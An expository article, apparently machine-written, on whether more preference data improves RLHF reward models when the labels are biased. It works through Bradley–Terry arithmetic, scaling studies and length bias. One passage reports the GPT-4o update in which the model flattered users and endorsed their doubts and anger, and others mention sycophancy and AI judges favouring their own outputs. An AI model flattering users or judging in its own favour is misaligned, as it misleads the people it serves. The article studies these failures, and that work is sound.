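# Whether more preference data improves reward models when the data is biased

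## Reward models, preference data and the kinds of error in it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a changed final layer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which they adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, so developers collect comparisons and train the reward model to predict them. The language model they train or steer with the scores is called the policy.

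Preference comparisons come from paid labellers, other AI systems and ordinary users, all of whom make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, but others are biased in one direction, as when labellers pick the longer or more agreeable answer more often than its quality warrants. Whether more comparisons still improve a reward model when the mistakes are biased is also a practical question, because collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

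### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one. The public datasets surveyed in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) contained from about 10,000 to 300,000 pairs. The label gives only the relative quality of the two responses, so the preferred one may still be poor.

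To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.50 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and the result as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

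Training minimises the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label. If the labeller preferred A, the loss on the pair above is 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, it is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other. With 100 labels on the same pair, 73 for A and 27 for B, the total loss is lowest when the score difference equals the logarithm of 73/27, which is again about 1. Real datasets seldom have 100 labels on one pair, but similar pairs recur and the same arithmetic applies. The scores settle where they best reproduce the frequencies in the labels, whatever caused those frequencies. The infinite-data solution for a source is the set of scores that training would settle on with unlimited pairs from that source.

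### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random label noise consists of mistakes that don't depend on the features of the responses, such as when a labeller clicks the wrong button or loses concentration. If each label is flipped with probability 0.3 on the pair where 73% of careful labels favour A, the share for A drops to 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.59. The fitted score difference shrinks from 1 to 0.37, but A still scores higher. As long as noise flips fewer than half of the labels and there are enough pairs to estimate the order reliably, it reduces the reward model's confidence without changing the order of the responses.

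Experimental results are fairly consistent with this. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, as the arithmetic suggests. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half of its labels arbitrary still scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark. When all the labels were arbitrary, it scored 0.532, close to chance.

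Systematic bias is different because the mistakes consistently favour responses with a certain feature. When that feature predicts the label in training but is not what makes a response good, it is a spurious feature. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the example of raters under sustained distress, who might come to favour consoling answers. If a fraction f of the labels come from such raters, and their shift in judgement raises the chance of choosing the consoling answer by δ, the average chance across all labels rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03, which turns an even 0.50 into 0.53 and gives the consoling answer a score advantage of about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account of distressed raters as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence of it from RLHF labelling. The algebra does not depend on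 the cause of the shift, so it would also apply to raters who favour bullet points.

The shift f × δ does not depend on the number of labels. With 100 independent labels, chance moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points either way, so a shift of 3 points is hard to see. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by half a point, and the estimate settles near 0.53. The extra 9,900 labels remove most of the random error but leave the systematic error, so the reward model learns the biased share more precisely. A developer therefore cannot use a result about random noise, however large the noise, to predict what happens under bias.

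Bias is not always easy to distinguish from preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, so a label that departs from the majority need not be a mistake. A preference for long answers is not always an error either, since a longer answer may contain an explanation that the reader needed. Calling a feature such as length spurious therefore requires a judgment about what the reward model should measure.

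### Where bias enters

*Prompts.* The French government runs compar:IA, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes. About 32% of the prompts concern science, technology and education, and 2.5% concern cooking, which the team suggests may reflect heavy use in schools. The voters are also self-selected, since they chose to visit the site. These imbalances don't make any single label wrong, but a reward model trained on the votes would see far more examples about science, technology and education than about cooking.

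The choice of models that write the responses can also bias preference data, even when every label is correct. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which one large model writes every preferred response and one small model writes every rejected one. The large model may well write the better answer each time, but it also has habits that the small model may not share. If it uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small model in 40%, a classifier that sees only bullet points identifies the preferred response with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. Curci and colleagues prove the general formula, assuming that the two models write independently, and note that the gap does not average out as the dataset grows. A gap can even be absent overall but large within a subject, if the large model uses some kind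 of formatting more than the small model in mathematics and less elsewhere. Their experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the formula depends only on the data, so it also applies to a reward model's training set.

*Labellers and their instructions.* Companies commonly buy labels from vendors and agree with them on long instruction documents that cover priorities and corner cases. Lambert observes that some biases persist despite the instructions because they reflect human habits that nobody thinks to list, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The form that labellers fill in also affects the data. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better"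 to "B is much better", with no midpoint, and then reduced each answer to a binary label. A labeller who found the two responses equal still had to choose, and whatever swayed that choice entered the data with the same weight as a strong preference.

*AI judges.* Language models now do much of the labelling, and their errors have their own patterns. The best studied is position bias. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, swapping the order of two answers can change the judge's choice. A judge that favours the first answer adds a systematic bias towards one model if that model's answers always come first, but something close to random noise if the collector shuffles the order. Shuffling does not help against self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over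 those of other models. Self-preference is also hard to measure, because a strong judge's own answer may really be the better one.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This account is the company's reconstruction after the event, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates how a very large supply of feedback can change a model's behaviour in ways that its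 collectors did not want.

Biases from any of these stages end up in the preference labels, which do not record the stage a bias came from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that certain features of style were more common in the preferred responses. This count cannot show how much of the difference comes from labellers' taste and how much from differences between the models that wrote the responses.

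### What "more data" can mean

The simplest way to get more data is to collect more pairs from the same source, with the same kinds of prompts, models and labellers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) did this in a controlled way, growing a dataset from 600 to 300,000 pairs by adding prompts while keeping the response-writing model, the labeller and the number of pairs per prompt fixed. Adding pairs this way leaves any systematic bias in the source unchanged.

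A developer can instead add pairs from another source. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into about 15 million pairs by pairing answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. Forum voters have their own habits, which may offset or compound those of paid labellers. Preference data comes from mixed sources often enough that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses reward modelling to test methods that give training examples different weights.

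The remaining option is to construct pairs so that the developer decides in advance what the label will depend on. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without asking a labeller which is better. Lambert describes a similar method for instruction-following. A model writes one poem about a goldfish with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g, and another without that instruction. The developer then adds both poems to the dataset under the prompt that includes the instruction, with the compliant poem as the preferred response. Advice to "get more data" is of little use unless the adviser specifies which of these operations they mean.

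### What "improves" can mean

The easiest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that the label favours. Those pairs are set aside from the collected data, so they carry the same bias as the training data. A reward model that has learned to favour length will therefore have higher accuracy when the labels also favour length.

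Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of pairs that someone else collected, so it partly avoids this problem. It does not always rise with held-out accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets modestly improved held-out accuracy, but on most tasks of the benchmark they used, adding pairs from most of the datasets did not help and sometimes made results worse.

A more targeted test uses pairs in which style and quality conflict. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. Very early in training, their reward model got 82% right where the preferred response was longer and only 57% where it was shorter, a difference that a single average would have hidden. With more training, accuracy rose slowly on the second group and stayed about the same on the first.

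Developers ultimately care about the quality of the policy's output. The usual way to measure a reward model's effect on that quality without a full round of reinforcement learning is best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the output comes from further out in the tail of the scores, where a small undeserved bonus for some feature can decide which response wins. Aouad and colleagues took N as high as 8,192. People could not read so many responses, so they used a gold reward model to judge the outputs. This is a much larger reward model that stands in for true preferences in an experiment. It makes exact measurement possible, but any bias in it is treated as a true preference.

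When the judges are people or AI systems whose taste in style may colour the result, researchers often apply style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in 2024 for a public ranking of language models by users' votes, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to reward models. For each pair they compute the difference D between the reward model's two scores and a set of style differences Z, covering length in tokens and the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Each style difference is relative to the pair's total, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as about 0.02, and 20 against 40 as 0.33. They then fit a logistic regression of the label on both:

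P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α × D + β × Z).

The weights β capture what style alone can predict about the labels, and α reflects what the scores add. In the ranking of language models, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, below most of the leading models. Wang and colleagues found that the adjustment made little difference on labels from trained annotators who worked under guidelines and quality checks, but a large difference on crowd votes and on labels from GPT-4. This suggests that style influenced the crowd votes and the GPT-4 labels more than it influenced the trained annotators' labels.

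Style control is still a correction to observational data. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer is long because it explains its reasoning step by step, and the regression would then attribute some of that quality to style. Style control also corrects only for the features included in the regression.

### Three views

Some researchers hold that more data helps even when it is flawed. They can cite Aouad and colleagues, whose best-of-N gains kept growing with the number of comparisons, though ever more slowly, after random noise had changed a third of the labels. Others hold that more data cannot remove the limit set by bias, because more pairs from a biased source only bring the reward model closer to what it would learn from infinite data from that source. Still others hold that selection and labelling quality decide the outcome, and that a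 small set of well-chosen pairs can beat a much larger set put together carelessly.

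## The case that more data helps even when it is flawed

The argument for more data starts with averaging. If 55% of careful judges prefer response A to response B, and random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels, A still receives a majority of the labels (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53).

Random labeling mistakes increase the sample a developer needs. With n labels, chance moves the observed share by about 0.5/√n in either direction. A developer needs 400 labels for a 5-point lead for A over an even split to be twice that size, and about 1,100, or 2.8 times as many, for a 3-point lead. In general, if random mistakes reverse a fraction e of the labels, the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². That factor is about 6 when e is 30% and 25 when e is 40%.

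Whether to buy flawed labels then depends partly on price. At 20% noise, flawed labels teach a developer more per dollar if they cost less than 36% as much as careful ones. Votes and clicks from ordinary users cost almost nothing, so they may be worth collecting even at high rates of random error.

### How reward models cope with random mistakes

The arithmetic above assumes many labels on one pair, but a reward model has to average across different pairs that share features. Experiments suggest it can. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the effect of swapping up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped and fell to chance only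 at 50%.

The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. For the DeBERTa model, it halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a reward model built on the larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 33%. If the shrinkage is uniform, it doesn't harm best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Averaging only helps if the labels still carry some signal, though, and they carry none when half of them are swapped at random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on such labels still ordered responses by length. Random label noise can therefore leave a consistent bias in a reward model's scores.

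Noisy labels also do more harm in some subjects than in others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, making a quarter of the labels arbitrary lowered the score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804. Scores on safety questions held up well even under heavier noise, while scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. This fits the arithmetic, since extra data is most necessary when careful judges are almost evenly split. If 90% of them agree on a pair, fewer than 20 labels are enough to establish the order after 20% noise, while a pair with 55% agreement needs 1,100.

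### How fast the benefit grows

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the experimental design that later work on this question follows. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

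Repeating the same pairs reduced the loss much less than adding new ones. After one pass over 2,000 pairs, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same pairs gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct pairs gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also worked out why selection can tolerate random error. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, that both follow a normal distribution, and that both average zero. Among responses with score s, the average true quality is

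s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 has an average true quality of 1. The score overstates quality, but expected quality always rises with the score, and more training data reduces Var(Z). The measured gold scores, however, rose and then fell as selection became more intense, even though every label agreed with the gold reward model. The reward models' errors therefore cannot all have been independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues suspect features such as length, which may track quality among ordinary responses but not extreme ones. They found that more data raised the gold scores and lessened the decline, but they found no clean formula for its effect.

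Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their theory treats the possible responses as draws from a normal distribution of gold reward with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to any given prompt. Even a policy that makes perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of many draws improves slowly. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.9 above it. The resulting bound is

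gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, K equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 when N is 8,192. The bound does not rise with more data if K is small, or with harder selection if M is small.

Aouad and colleagues describe a dataset that lets a policy come within a constant factor of the bound. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and rank each response by its share of wins. When the labels are noisy, each response's share averages over all its opponents, and the reward lost to ranking mistakes tends to zero as the number of responses grows. This proves the averaging argument for labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the gold reward as the score, which makes the better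 response always more likely to win a comparison. A labeller who favours length can break that condition.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. A single language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They tested the reward models on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every dataset size from 600 pairs upwards, they tried many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached.

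For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A statistical test could not separate the first two curves for this model, but it favoured the square-root-log curve for the two larger reward models. That curve fitted about as well when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

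The curve keeps rising but flattens quickly. Between 600 and 6,000 pairs, √(log M) rises by 0.42 (from 2.53 to 2.95), and between 30,000 and 300,000 pairs it rises by 0.34. The first increase takes 5,400 extra pairs and the second takes 270,000, so each extra pair in the second range adds about one sixtieth as much on average. If the curve continued, going from 300,000 to 3 million pairs would add another 0.31. That might still be worthwhile for a developer with cheap labels, but probably not for one who pays people for each comparison.

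Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models. They drew each label at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The square-root-log curve still accounted for roughly 95% of the variation. For the smallest model, a curve in log M fitted very slightly better.

This is good evidence that the pattern of growth holds under random noise, but the noise was milder than one might expect from the figure of one third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes fall mostly on pairs that the gold reward model scores almost equally, so the response chosen by mistake is usually only slightly worse. The same number of mistakes spread evenly across all pairs would do more damage.

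Two other features of the design make the result more favourable than a developer should expect. The experiment used the gold reward model to choose the best N for each dataset, whereas a developer has no such model and must guess when further selection starts to do harm. The number of prompts also grew with the number of pairs, from 2 at 600 pairs to 1,000 at 300,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. Collecting more pairs on the same prompts might help less. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

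### From random noise to bias

The most serious objection to this evidence is that the noise was random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both random and systematic mistakes by flipping labels either at random or according to the length of the responses. It used Anthropic's comparisons and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. With direct preference optimisation, accuracy at telling the preferred response from the rejected one changed as follows.

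| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Depending on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The length-dependent figures do not fall steadily, which suggests that they vary a good deal from run to run, and results from one small model are not enough to establish the size of the effect. A different training method proposed in the paper lost only 3.5 points when 10% of the labels were flipped by length, from 66.8% to 63.3%, but it fell to 52.0% when 40% were. Still, the comparison shows that results on random noise do not guarantee similar results on biased data.

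More data can help even when the noise is not purely random, because a biased dataset also contains random error, which more data reduces. In the earlier example of a 3-point bias, chance and bias together give a typical error of about 5.8 points with 100 labels, 3.4 with 1,000 and just over 3.0 with 10,000. The first tenfold increase removes 2.4 points of error and the second removes about 0.35. More data from a biased source is therefore worth having while chance is the larger of the two errors, even though the bias would remain with unlimited data.

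Many real datasets may be in that position. A set of 100,000 pairs can contain only a few hundred on tax law or on poems in a particular form. A small bias also doesn't change the order of most comparisons. If a longer response gets an undeserved bonus of 0.12 in score, the order reverses only where the shorter response is better by less than 0.12. This argument weakens as the dataset or the bias grows, so a very large set of real human judgements with known flaws is a more demanding test.

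### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM*, by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University, is the largest such experiment discussed here. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million StackExchange pairs, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more vote. The labels have familiar flaws. For example, longer answers tend to get somewhat more votes, though Wang and colleagues argue that a longer answer often reflects more effort.

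The StackExchange labels were also less flawed than those from some other forums. Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7 billion parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. When they removed pairs whose labels conflicted with another reward model's scores, the Quora score rose to 85.4, but the StackExchange score rose only to 84.9. They attribute the difference to stricter quality control on StackExchange. Their main result therefore concerns more data from a fairly good source.

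A reward model learned a good deal from StackExchange pairs that looked unreliable because the two answers differed by only one or two votes. On several benchmarks, a model trained only on such pairs matched one trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more votes, and it did better on one of them, but it scored lower on RewardBench (79.9 against 85.2). Training on the mathematics forum alone gave a RewardBench score of 83.3, close to the score from training on the whole site, so the preferences learned from votes on mathematics answers applied to other subjects.

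The effect of scaling up to 15 million pairs depended on the test. Wang and colleagues divided their tests into three groups and measured the loss on each throughout training.

The adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains an inserted factual error, drifts off topic or leaves the answer incomplete. For reward models of all three sizes, loss on these tests fell as a power law in the number of training pairs. This is the experiment's best evidence that more data helps even when it is flawed, because a reward model that relies on surface polish should fail these tests, and models trained on more votes failed less often.

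The objective tests cover mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following, and their answers can be checked by a program or an answer key. The 72 billion parameter model improved on all of them. The 7 billion parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model did not generalise to any. Extra votes apparently help here only if the model can already recognise a correct answer.

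The labels for the subjective tests came from crowd votes on the Chatbot Arena website, from trained annotators and from GPT-4. More data did not help on these tests at any model size, and in some cases the loss rose.

In the largest run, the training loss of the 72 billion parameter model dropped sharply at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. If they are right, a model trained on a smaller dataset might not learn that representation. But the drop happened only once, in one run, and other explanations are possible.

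### How more votes reduced the reliance on length

A reward model can begin with a bias toward longer responses and then lose some of it. Early on, the model was 82% accurate on pairs where the longer response won, but only 57% accurate on pairs where the shorter one won. It uses length first because length is easy to detect and predicts the label more often than not. After that, most of what it still has to learn is in the pairs where the shorter response won.

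This follows from the logistic loss, under which each pair pushes the score difference by 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If a longer answer won and the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. If a shorter answer won and the model gave that outcome 0.3, the push is 0.7, seven times as strong. To fit both pairs, the model needs a feature that accounts for both outcomes, such as whether the answer addresses the question. If the longer answer were preferred in 60% of 15 million pairs, the other 6 million would help correct the bias toward length. In the experiment, accuracy on these pairs rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training.

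Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's choices correlated with length and formatting. Both correlations tended to fall as the data and the model grew, but they remained above the correlations in the votes. The team takes the excess as a sign that the model had relied too much on style, though part of it would appear in any case. If voters chose the longer answer 60% of the time and a model could use only length, it would be most accurate if it always chose the longer answer, and its choices would then correlate with length far more than the votes did. The excess therefore reflects how little the model had learned to use besides style, and its decline suggests that more data supplied other evidence.

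This process corrects a reward model that exaggerates a pattern in its labels, but only if some other feature explains why the shorter answers won. When voters chose an answer because it was long, no such feature exists, and the model fits the votes best by keeping its preference for length.

### Why the subjective tests did not improve

The flat results on subjective tests are a problem for the view that more data helps, because when no answer key exists, developers mainly want a reward model to capture preferences about tone, clarity and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results are partly due to the tests themselves. As their reward model gave less weight to length and formatting, it agreed less with labellers who still rewarded them, so its measured loss rose even where its judgement had improved.

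Two automated evaluations of the same policy's output, using best-of-N with N = 256, give this explanation some support. On Arena Hard, which instructs the AI judge to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, results with the 72 billion parameter model kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which asks the judge only for the best output from a human perspective, results peaked at 0.6 million pairs. Alpaca Eval scores rose and fell with response length, and the reward model chose shorter responses as training went on.

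After style control, the 72 billion parameter model did better than the 7 billion parameter model on most subjective tests, but neither improved with more data, so style does not fully explain why more data failed to help. This is clearest on the trained annotators' labels, where style control hardly changed the results and the loss still did not fall. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question. They suspect that forum voters' preferences conflict with the labellers' in other ways, and mention emotional and cultural preferences as possible factors they could not measure.

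The forum votes did help with subjective judgements once the team combined them with other data. The team took reward models trained on the votes, trained them further on three existing preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, and compared them with models trained on the same datasets without the votes. With the smallest dataset, which came from trained annotators, the votes raised the 72 billion parameter model's accuracy on crowd preferences from 64.8% to 66.7% after style control, and its accuracy on mathematics problems from 69.9% to 77.2%. With the largest dataset, the gains shrank to 0.8 and 3.7 points, and on a few other tests the votes made the results slightly worse.

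In this role, the forum votes teach the reward model what generally makes an answer good, and the smaller dataset adjusts it to the preferences the developer wants. The team also tested the method in reinforcement learning by training two 72 billion parameter reward models, one with the votes and one without, and using each to train a policy. On Alibaba's internal tests, the policy whose reward model had learned from the votes scored 64.5 on programming and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other policy. Both reward models also learned from Alibaba's own preference data, so the comparison measures how much 15 million votes add to a carefully collected dataset, not how well they would replace one.

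## The case that bias sets a limit quantity cannot remove

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on more votes from the same forum reduced the reward models' overweighting of length, but the added votes provided no signal to weight length less than the voters did.

### Why training converges on the bias

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, as Lambert explains, which means that they look for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as finding the reward function closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single pair with many labels, the average loss has two parts:

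average loss = entropy of the labels + KL(label shares, predicted shares).

The entropy reflects how much the labellers disagree, and training cannot change it. The KL term is zero only when the predicted shares equal those in the labels. The formula has no term for response quality, so quality affects the scores only through the labels.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the real reward, apart from a constant added to all of them. This supports collecting more data if the labels are sound. But the "real reward" in the theorem is whatever reward generated the labels, so if labellers add a bonus for length, the reward model will learn that bonus too.

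In a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), the true score is a weighted sum of 20 features with weights w*. The biased labeller uses the weights w* + μv, where v is a random direction and μ sets the strength of the bias. Even with unlimited labels from this labeller, a reward model would learn weights in the direction of w* + μv instead of w*.

A reward model can also converge to an unwanted result when no labeller is mistaken. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that when labellers have different preferences, no algorithm can recover their average reward for every population, even with infinitely many comparisons. Suppose that 30% of labellers score response A above B by 4 points, and the other 70% score B above A by 1 point. The average difference favours A by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, but A wins only 48% of the labels, so the reward model scores B slightly higher. Whether that is an error depends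 on whether the developer wanted the average reward or the majority's choice.

### One pair with more and more labels

Suppose careful judges prefer the shorter of two answers 55% of the time. The log-odds of that preference are ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, in the same units as the score difference in a Bradley–Terry model. If the labellers' bias shifts the log-odds by 0.5 towards the longer answer, they become 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the shorter answer wins only 42.6% of the labels.

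The table gives the chance that a majority of independent labels picks the longer answer, which careful judges would on balance reject.

| Labels on the pair | Majority wrong without the lean | Majority wrong with the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 57% |
| 11 | 37% | 69% |
| 101 | 16% | 93% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

More labels make the majority more reliable when there is no lean, but with this lean they make it more likely to be wrong. At 1,001 labels, the chance of a correct majority is about one in a million. The fitted score difference also becomes more likely to have the wrong sign as labels are added. With 11 labels, its standard error is about 0.6, so it could easily fall on the correct side of zero. With 1,001 labels, the estimate is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.06.

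Training would even penalise a reward model that was already correct. If it correctly predicts a 55% preference for the shorter answer, its average loss on these labels is 0.713, worse than the 0.693 it would get from predicting 50%. If it predicts the biased share of 42.6%, its loss is 0.682. Held-out labels have the same bias, so a developer who checked only held-out loss would choose the wrong reward model.

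A lean of 0.5 log-odds toward longer answers reverses the majority preference only where fewer than 62% of careful judges favour the shorter answer. The harm may therefore be small for a developer whose prompts mostly have clear winners, but large for one who trains on close calls about tone or clarity.

If labellers tend to favour longer responses on every pair, a reward model can learn that tendency from the whole dataset, without 1,001 labels on any one pair. A bias may also be confined to certain prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters' bias to be concentrated where the rater's state matters to the judgement, and to be shared by raters working in the same conditions. Such a bias could look negligible on average and still reverse the ranking of responses to those prompts.

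### A precise boundary in the wrong place

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on length. An answer that is one unit lower in quality than another but three units longer scores higher by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer the worse answer 62% of the time.

The decision boundary consists of the pairs on which the reward model is indifferent. If ΔQ is the difference in quality between two answers and ΔL the difference in length, the boundary is the line

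ΔQ + 0.5 × ΔL = 0,

so two extra units of length make up for one lost unit of quality. If only quality matters, the correct boundary is ΔQ = 0. The two lines cross at the point where the answers are equal in both respects, and the reward model misranks every pair in the two wedges between them.

The share of pairs in the wedges depends on the data. If the two differences are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, the wedges contain about 15% of pairs. If better answers also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.8, the wedges contain only about 7%. The same reward model's error rate therefore roughly doubles between data with that correlation and data without it.

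More pairs reduce the uncertainty about the slope of the boundary. In the independent case, if labellers give length a weight of 0.5, 100 pairs would usually produce an estimate between 0.05 and 0.95, and a developer might be lucky and get a value near zero. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate would usually fall between 0.45 and 0.55, and a value near zero would be practically impossible.

### When correct labels teach the wrong feature

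In the cases so far, the labellers themselves favoured length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study a less obvious case in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They assume that people's preferences depend only on causal features, meaning those that determine how good a response is, so changing only a spurious feature would not change those preferences.

Their theory concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it computes rewards from the policy. A response's implicit reward is β × log(new probability / old probability), where the old probability comes from the model before training and β controls how strongly training discourages departures from that model. DPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair.

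Moya and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses. To get an exact solution, they also assume that the differences in implicit reward are small enough for a straight line to replace the logistic curve.

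In the simplest case there is one quality feature and one length feature, both scaled so that the squared differences average 1. Let m_Q and m_L be the average amounts by which preferred responses exceed rejected ones in quality and length, and let c be the average product of the two differences, which measures how closely they move together. With unlimited data, the change in the weight on length is

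(2/β) × (m_L − c × m_Q) / (1 − c²).

Moya and colleagues call the term with m_L "mean spurious bias". If β is 1, preferred responses are longer by 0.2 on average and c is zero, length gets a weight of 0.4. The term with c × m_Q is correlation leakage, in which some of the weight that belongs on quality moves to a correlated feature. Leakage can make the weight on length negative. If c is 0.5, m_Q is 0.4 and preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average, length gets a weight of about −0.53, so the policy learns to avoid long responses.

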